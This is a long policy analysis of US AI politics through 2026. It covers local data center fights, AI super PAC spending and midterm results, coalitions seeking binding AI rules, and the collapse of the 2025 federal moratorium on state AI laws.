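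Local concessions often overcome opposition. In Hermantown, Google cut its plan from four buildings to three, agreed to monitor nearby wells and dropped a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks. The council approved the project unanimously on October 30, and one member said the decision was "not about AI" (Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota*). In Westlake, Texas, a settlement of nearly $2 million, with noise limits and a landscaped barrier, ended a dispute with a neighboring city and its homeowners. Kingston, Georgia, which its mayor said had been "in dire straits," approved a data center despite fierce protests because the city needed the $2 million a year that the developer expects the project to generate (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Kingston data center*).

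Payments don't satisfy all opponents. Three lawsuits continue in Hermantown, and a developer in Pennsylvania met resistance even after offering $10,000 to each of thousands of households. Developers who can't win over one town can try another. Georgia now has 2,882 megawatts under construction, more than Northern Virginia's 2,420, partly because land and power are cheap there (WVTF's *As Virginia's data center buildout shifts, Georgia takes the lead in construction* (2026)). Virginians who objected to noise or farmland loss get what they wanted when a project moves to Georgia, but the move doesn't change the models that the data center will train.

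### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect the two issues. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centers, and he has since introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Washington Examiner's columnist, who supports it, describes its aim as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Developers need more and more computing power to train better models, so a ban on new data centers would eventually slow them down. The idea has some Republican support. Chuck Gray, who won the party's primary for Wyoming's open House seat, also ran on a federal ban.

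Trump argues that communities that refuse data centers give up jobs and tax revenue, and he considers the buildings essential to beating China in AI. Construction unions have lobbied Congress for data centers because the projects employ many of their members. Brookings warns that a slowdown could hurt the wider economy, since recent stock market gains depend heavily on a few technology companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

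The moratorium also has a weakness as safety policy. It would block a new data center for a hospital network or a streaming service, but developers could still train new models in existing data centers. The owners of those centers might even gain, since limits on construction make existing capacity more valuable, as National Law Review notes. Supporters could reply that a pause is meant to buy time for proper rules, and that companies would be more willing to accept rules if they couldn't build without them.

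Congress is far from testing that argument. During the November debate on the energy bill, Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, proposed a much smaller step, a ban on data centers on public lands. Senate Republicans blocked Merkley's effort to guarantee votes on the amendments (KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026)).

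## AI as an issue in United States elections

On November 3, 2026, voters angry about data centers could also vote in races for Congress and 36 governorships. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Their majorities will affect AI policy regardless of AI's role in the result, because the majority party picks the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and which companies get subpoenas.

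Elections also replace some legislators and make others fear losing their seats. A member who sees colleagues lose over an issue may change her position even if nothing has changed in her own district. She may instead back away from AI regulation after millions of dollars in hostile ads defeat a candidate who supported it. Wealthy AI investors tried to create this fear of hostile ads in 2026, and their opponents raised money to counter it.

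### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation under one national rulebook that would override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge describes the method as building a huge fund, spending it against candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and giving to friendly candidates in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network includes a super PAC that supports Democrats, Think Big, and one that supports Republicans, American Mission. It also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

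Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, and it also has an arm for each party. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the group on the condition that none of it went to elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
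| Aim | One light national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei; Anthropic, for non-election work |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

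The spending totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit, and the Public First total is the group's own figure. The totals are an imprecise measure of campaign spending. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports. That is about $38 million less than the two totals combined. Some of the gap is money for state races, and some is probably advertising that didn't mention a candidate. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as both networks together.

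Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, published on the morning of the election, that most of the networks' TV and digital ads avoided AI. Voters who saw the ads would rarely have learned that they were funded because of AI policy. The results of these races are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. Legislators may have learned more from them, since candidates usually know who is spending for or against them.

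### The New York primary

The most expensive contest over AI was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional district in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

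This doesn't look like a defeat for AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. It isn't good evidence that money decides elections either, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. But a state legislator considering a similar bill may notice only that the original bill's author attracted $8 million in opposition and lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, who thinks the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet about AI safety.

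The victory led some of Leading the Future's backers to withdraw their support. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees protested strongly after the race, and that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. The Daily Caller News Foundation dates his withdrawal to September. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's staff seem to have done more immediate damage to the network than voters did, perhaps because a company that depends on scarce researchers can't easily ignore them.

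### The retreat from close races

Both networks then mostly stayed out of contested general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to such races by late October. At that point Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its general election spending reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and it finished with just over $20 million left.

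Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center boom. Leading the Future has a different explanation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group considered primaries a better place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy. That's plausible, since turnout is low in primaries and voters can't rely on party labels. It doesn't fully explain why a group with so much money sat out races that would decide control of Congress, though it may have been saving for 2028.

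South Carolina was the big exception. As Republican Senator Darline Graham became at risk of losing in the final weeks, American Mission and a linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to help her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews also had a broad technology program that included online protections for children and phone-free schools, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

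Carson told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports an estimate by the polling firm J.L. Partners that the country swung 15 points toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026. A swing of that size would have left a Republican in South Carolina about three points ahead, so something beyond the national mood hurt Graham. Data centers may have contributed. But the AI money arrived because she was already in trouble, so her loss can't show that the money or its source hurt her.

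### Why the win records mean little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%. The difference mostly reflects how each group chose its candidates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 43 wins out of 48, with 39 from the first group and four from the second. Leading the Future won 41, with two races outstanding. A group could approach a perfect record by giving a small sum to every member in a safe seat.

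Seat counts also leave out how the money was divided. White's *Election results* examined the combined primary spending of AI and crypto super PACs in 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the dollars went to the losing side.

Closer contests are more informative. Stan reports that Fortune found most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the tightest races. UA.News similarly reports that the Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans it backed. So in close races, a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network was helping.

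The networks' winners also haven't promised to vote as their donors would like. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" on AI. The group spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. At best, such spending gets donors a hearing when lawmakers negotiate a bill's text, which can't be measured from election results.

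### Races fought over data centers

Candidates talked much more about data centers than about AI models. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor aired ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis reported by Semafor and quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, spent millions of dollars on ads that called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in an August memo. The committee had a reason to exaggerate, because it wrote the memo to persuade the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. Brown won, but Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points in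 2024, and a 15-point swing would have been enough to elect a Democrat there even if data centers had not been an issue.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa ran an ad in which someone asks a chatbot why her electric bill is going up. Governor Greg Abbott had already ordered an audit of data centers and turned against their tax breaks, but he lost anyway. Several other candidates also shifted:

- Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, said in June 2025 that he was proud of Amazon's $20 billion data center investment. In August 2026 he signed an order restricting developers, and he won reelection.
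- Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium on construction. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue in the race.
- Donalds promised in his primary to protect Florida from data centers that raise electricity rates, and he won.

Opposing data centers evidently did not guarantee a win, and nobody can know how Abbott or Rogers would have done had they not changed position. But fear of voters changed what politicians did. Shapiro's order and Abbott's audit were both government actions taken before anyone voted.

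### New members and new chairs

Scott Wiener, who wrote both the vetoed SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53 as a California state senator, will represent San Francisco in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. The group also supported Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law and won the state's 8th district. That law mainly targeted algorithms that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending, so Wiener has much more experience with rules for frontier developers. El-Sayed goes further than either, according to Curi, and wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence.

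These are three votes out of 535, and new members don't chair committees, but they can contribute their knowledge of the subject. Wiener, for example, can tell colleagues which clauses of his California bills companies fought hardest. Public First also helped Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, win a close primary.

The change in committee control may matter sooner. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, Miller and colleagues report. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Altman declined to testify in September, but he would find it much harder to refuse a subpoena. Companies' disclosures under oath about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could also strengthen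 or weaken the case for a law.

### How much AI mattered

Democrats gained nine Senate seats, and turnout reached 49% of eligible voters, the second-highest rate in a midterm since 1914, according to Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms* (2026). Within days, data centers had become part of the explanation for the results. Trish, a political scientist, traces this idea partly to unusual local alliances that formed before the election in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026).

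The main post-election studies examine who voted and who changed sides. J.L. Partners polled 1,000 people on election day and drew on more than 30,000 interviews from the campaign. It found that 35% of Trump's 2024 voters stayed home, compared with 22% of Kamala Harris's, and that 8% of Trump's voters switched to Democrats. It estimated that turnout accounted for 10 points of the 15-point swing and switching for the other five.

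*Turnout or persuasion?* (Bronner, 2026) used precinct results from 13 Senate races and reached a similar result. About 70% of the Democratic gain came from changes in who voted and about a fifth from people switching sides. Because ballots are secret, these figures are estimates from a statistical model, but two quite different methods gave the same broad pattern.

Both studies suggest that few people switched mainly because of AI. J.L. Partners found that 33% of voters chose the cost of living or the economy as their top issue and that no other issue got more than 9%. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, said AI came last among the things that drove their vote, at 1%. Even if everyone in that 1% had switched from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin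 would have moved by only two points.

Many people voted to oppose the president. In a J.L. Partners poll, about 48% of people who voted Democratic said they were rejecting Trump, not endorsing what the party proposed. In a Colorado exit poll, nearly half of voters said they wanted to signal opposition to him, and three Republican members of Congress lost as their districts swung by 10 points or more (The Colorado Sun's *5 major takeaways from an election 2026 exit poll in Colorado* (2026)). Rutinel's predecessor had won by less than one point in 2024, so a much smaller swing would have elected almost any Democrat.

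AI could still have affected the election, either through another issue or through turnout. Only 3% of voters named the Iran war as their top concern, but J.L. Partners' founding director, James Johnson, blamed it for the anger about prices, and people in his focus groups made the same connection (PJ Media's *Now We Know Who to Blame for the 'Blue Tsunami'* (2026)). Data centers could have influenced votes in the same way through electricity bills, though on a smaller scale. Data centers could also have reduced turnout. About 39% of Trump's rural voters stayed home, and some of them may have been angry about data centers near their farms, but the published figures don't show how many stayed home for that reason rather than over gas prices.

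Issue rankings also don't measure which policies people would accept. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators could therefore regulate AI without much risk, even if few voters would punish them for doing nothing. That helps politicians who already want a law, but it won't force others to support one.

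### Evidence that would isolate an AI effect

Most claims about the election compare winners with losers, which in a wave election mostly means comparing Democrats with Republicans. A better test is how much better or worse a candidate did than her party. Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, finds that Democrats gained nearly everywhere and that few politicians ran far ahead of or behind their parties. If that holds up, the choices individual candidates made about data centers can't have mattered much in most places, although a national effect could still have hurt every Republican about equally.

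If data centers caused Husted's defeat, he should have done worse than other Ohio Republicans on the same ballot who faced no such attacks, and the gap should be largest near planned or existing data centers. Researchers can check this with public precinct results, but they would have to compare precincts with similar voting histories and incomes, because developers often choose rural land where Republicans do well anyway.

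A national swing toward Democrats can't explain who wins a race between two Democrats. In one such race, Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC whose ads openly attack candidates over AI, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. This result is more informative than the group's other win, in Montana, where it opposed a Republican in a good year for Democrats. But Gonzalez-Torres also challenged Gomez on other issues, and one race is limited evidence.

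Bronner's state figures are a rougher check. Switching accounted for at least about a third of the Democratic gain in Georgia, Texas and South Carolina, where data centers were a prominent issue. But data centers were also prominent in Michigan, where more Harris voters moved to Rogers, the Republican, than Trump voters moved to El-Sayed. Rogers may have neutralized the issue by supporting a moratorium, or El-Sayed's other positions may have put some Harris voters off. Randomized experiments, in which a campaign shows an ad about AI to some voters and not to others, would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. Campaigns routinely run such tests but seldom publish the results.

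### Positions for 2028

Both sides are planning for the presidential election. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports, according to UA.News. Carson, who leads a group that raises money for AI safety, told Miller and colleagues that the issue would be a "litmus test" for politicians of both parties. Curi had predicted before the vote that each faction would claim victories and explain away losses.

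Some possible Democratic presidential candidates have taken positions on AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who warn that AI could cause human extinction while building bunkers. Shapiro has moved from promoting data centers to restricting them. Neither position commits a future president to requiring developers to test their models or report accidents.

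Party leaders increasingly disagree about AI. Republican leaders in Congress share Trump's worry that limits on data centers would help China. But Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Leading Democrats, meanwhile, regularly attack technology billionaires.

Ordinary voters have moved apart much less. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo published, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the parties differed little in places that voted to restrict data centers (Mills). CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data center nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic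 campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a national ban on building data centers, while El-Sayed's allies want much tougher limits on the industry. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

A clearer split between the parties on AI would help and hurt the chances of a law. If one presidential candidate supported binding rules and the other opposed them, voters who care about AI would have a real choice on the issue for the first time. But if AI becomes a test of party loyalty, a bill will lose the votes of Republican senators it needs, several of whom, including Josh Hawley, are now among the industry's harshest critics.

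## Coalitions for binding rules

Republican critics of the AI industry will find it easier to keep supporting a bill if churches, parents and governors in their own states also want it. Many such groups have asked for AI rules. In 2025 they defeated a measure that the White House and the largest technology companies wanted, but they have not yet agreed on a law to pass.

### What each group wants

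Parents and child-safety groups want companies held responsible for harm their chatbots cause children. Musicians want control over imitations of their voices, which Tennessee's ELVIS Act already restricts. Unions want protection for workers, although construction unions also want data centers built. A law could meet all three demands without requiring any developer to test a model for catastrophic risks.

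Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that evangelical opposition to AI starts from the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this might oppose superhuman AI even if engineers could make it safe. But religious groups don't all support a ban. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly".

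Populists on the right and left want government to be able to stop an AI developer from going ahead. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). On the left, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development. The bill covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and allows prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

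State officials mainly want to keep their own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a June letter in which 203 lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. In November, the National Governors Association took a softer position, asking Congress for a national framework under which the federal government would oversee risks of national scope and states would govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois address the kind of risk the governors would leave to the federal government, so governors may defend those laws less firmly than laws on children or fraud.

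Many AI researchers want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists know how to control it. Employees of the leading developers have asked for something weaker, a way for all companies to slow down together.

The companies' leaders have recently gone further than their staff asked. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested mandatory audits, a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before each new step (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article). Whether they would support a bill with those powers is untested.

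Consumer and safety groups have come closest to a joint program. In September, 20 organizations, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum demands (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They want binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

| Demand | Who backs it | Who objects or wants something else |
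|---|---|---|
| Protection for children and performers | Parents, musicians, many Republican governors | Few openly, but it leaves model training alone |
| Independent audits | Consumer and safety groups, Anthropic | Critics who fear costs for small firms |
| Government review before release | Bannon and other Trump allies, Anthropic | The White House, which wants review to stay voluntary |
| Freedom for states to set stricter rules | State lawmakers, consumer groups | Technology trade groups, which want one national standard |
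| A way to slow all developers together | Laboratory employees, OpenAI, Anthropic | Critics who expect a cartel |
| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar, many researchers and religious figures | Supporters of "targeted" rules, the White House |

The audit and state-powers demands could go into one bill, as the September letter shows. Combining state powers with a single national standard is much harder. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a December panel that companies need a consistent approach across all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks while states kept children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That division could be the basis of a bargain, but a law that gave Congress sole charge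 of catastrophic risks and then required little of developers would be worse for safety campaigners than no law.

### How the moratorium on state laws failed

At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, floated a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The House then passed a ten-year version inside President Trump's tax and spending bill. The provision attracted so little notice that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill without knowing about it, and later said she would have voted no. The measure was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

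The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass by simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions with no real bearing on the budget from such bills, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios (2025) reports that this backfired. The bill provided only $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband program. This gave governors without strong views on AI a financial stake in the outcome.

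By late June the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors (Inside Privacy). Unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organizations joined them. Parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to lawmakers, among them Megan Garcia, who is suing the maker of a chatbot she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI planned ads on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives of Cruz's past alarm about AI.

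Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, opponents still needed four Republican votes, because an amendment fails on a tie. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts four Republicans who had objected from the start, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Cruz therefore tried to win her over.

1. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses.
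2. On Monday, opponents pointed to language that still limited state laws placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She abandoned the deal within 24 hours and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole provision.
3. On Tuesday at about one in the morning, according to a lobbyist Woolf interviewed, everyone realized that the moratorium didn't have the votes. Shortly after four, the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Even Cruz voted to strike it.

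The final count overstates how decisively the moratorium was defeated. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who says that party leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite Republicans before they voted on the whole tax bill. Chilson called the result a "really close win". Cruz maintained that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it (Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had an interest in saying so, but the moratorium could plausibly have survived if one or two senators had changed their minds.

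The compromise would also have met the coalition's most prominent demands without helping the safety campaigners. It exempted laws on child safety and country music, but not laws like California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months later. Mowshowitz notes that hardly anyone in the debate mentioned catastrophic risk. The safety campaigners won largely because other groups rejected the compromise they were offered.

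### Why blocking is easier than passing

The groups that defeated the moratorium only had to agree that it should be removed. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, while Democrats such as Ed Markey want much stricter rules, and neither had to persuade the other. Conservative opponents could act out of distrust of Big Tech and progressive ones out of concern for consumers, and both could say so publicly because deleting a provision doesn't require a shared explanation.

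Supporters of a new law must agree on its text, and each clause can drive some of them away. A strict audit requirement might please Consumer Reports but lose Paxton's support. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas 51 would have been enough to strike the moratorium.

Opponents of AI rules benefit from the same asymmetry. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia still unseated a sitting Republican state senator in June, with 69.5% of the primary vote.

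Broad alliances sometimes get laws passed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed Woolf to the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets sexual deepfakes made without consent and had Melania Trump's support. But few companies had much reason to fight it, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of a bill that would let officials stop the release of a flagship product.

### Two open letters

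The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers included Bannon, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to the Center for AI Safety.

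The demand is strong, but the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, how to recognize superintelligence before someone builds it, or who would decide that scientists agree. The Sanders–Casar bill answers some of those questions, but it has been in committee since September 2026. Support from the statement's famous conservative signers hasn't so far led to a bloc of Republican votes.

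Employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon 1,224, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

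Support for the employees' open letter varied by lab. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces a tally in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)), so it was only partly a revolt of employees against their employers.

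One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought employee letters work when they put pressure on managers, and doubted that this one would change US policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know they don't understand the subject, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. The caucus formed in November is some evidence for the second view, since its co-chair Don Beyer cited warnings from company leaders and researchers, though he also cited the summer's cyberattacks.

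### The House caucus

Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19, 2026. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

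Besides convening experts after incidents, the caucus's members plan to write and endorse bills, brief congressional offices, campaign publicly, and give colleagues outside the relevant committees a way to take part. Unlike an open letter, a caucus can keep working after news coverage fades. But only committees can formally send a bill to the floor, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' authority.

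The members also disagree about what to do. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, while Casar and Yassamin Ansari, both founding members, want to ban superintelligence. Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also founding members, wrote the FRONTIER Act together, but Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance her new version without him. If the caucus can't keep those two working together, it will struggle to win over Republicans who have worked less on the subject.

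### Broad and vague, or narrow and precise

The Pacing the Frontier letter shows how vague wording can broaden a coalition. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct. A signer who feared extinction and one who worried about hacking could both accept the phrase "emerging risks", and "pace" alarmed fewer people than "pause".

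Nate Soares, who is skeptical about warning shots, called the letter progress but criticized it clause by clause. He thought it hid the main point, that many experts think AI could destroy civilization. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought "stop" would have lost the letter too many signatures.

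They disagree about whether a weak statement makes a stronger demand respectable or lets everyone feel they have already acted. Four months after the letter, leaders of both companies were proposing specific limits, which fits the first view. But further incidents and staff pressure could explain the change just as well, and Congress still hadn't passed anything.

A precise bill exposes its weaknesses early, which is painful but useful. Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so it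 probably wouldn't have counted. Supporters can find and fix a gap like that in a bill, but a letter that calls for "governance tools" is too vague to reveal one.

The September letter from 20 groups is a reasonable middle course because its three demands are specific enough to rule out a weak bill but leave room for negotiation. After the election, more than 50 groups proposed similar conditions for committee chairs, asking Democratic leaders to appoint only members who support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from industry super PACs (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

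### Company support and the charge of capture

The last of those conditions reflects a second dispute, over whether campaigners should accept help from AI companies. Company support splits the industry, which should make a law easier to pass. But distrust of Big Tech kept conservatives in the 2025 alliance, and a bill that Anthropic and OpenAI praise could lose them. Some already see the companies' appeals as a bid for protection.

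Regulatory capture is an industry's control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan capture because audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies can't. The article adds that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more.

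The argument about costs depends on how much evaluation a law requires, and from which companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. If a law required evaluation on that scale, it would take 40% of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million. But the state laws exempt such a company from their heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as they do. Startups that adapt smaller models would have no duties under the state laws or the bill. An annual audit would also probably cost far less than Anthropic's contract.

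The exemption leaves out smaller models, and safety advocates have long warned that people can download such models and strip their safeguards. Lowering the threshold to cover those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Limits on speed are a harder case than audits. A required wait between model generations would tend to preserve the current order of companies. A ceiling on capability would let other companies catch up with the leader, so it is hard to see as favoring incumbents. Much also depends on who runs the scheme. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the signers asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification, because government would probably be too slow. Amodei wanted government to mediate or at least permit such talks, for antitrust reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the left in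 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

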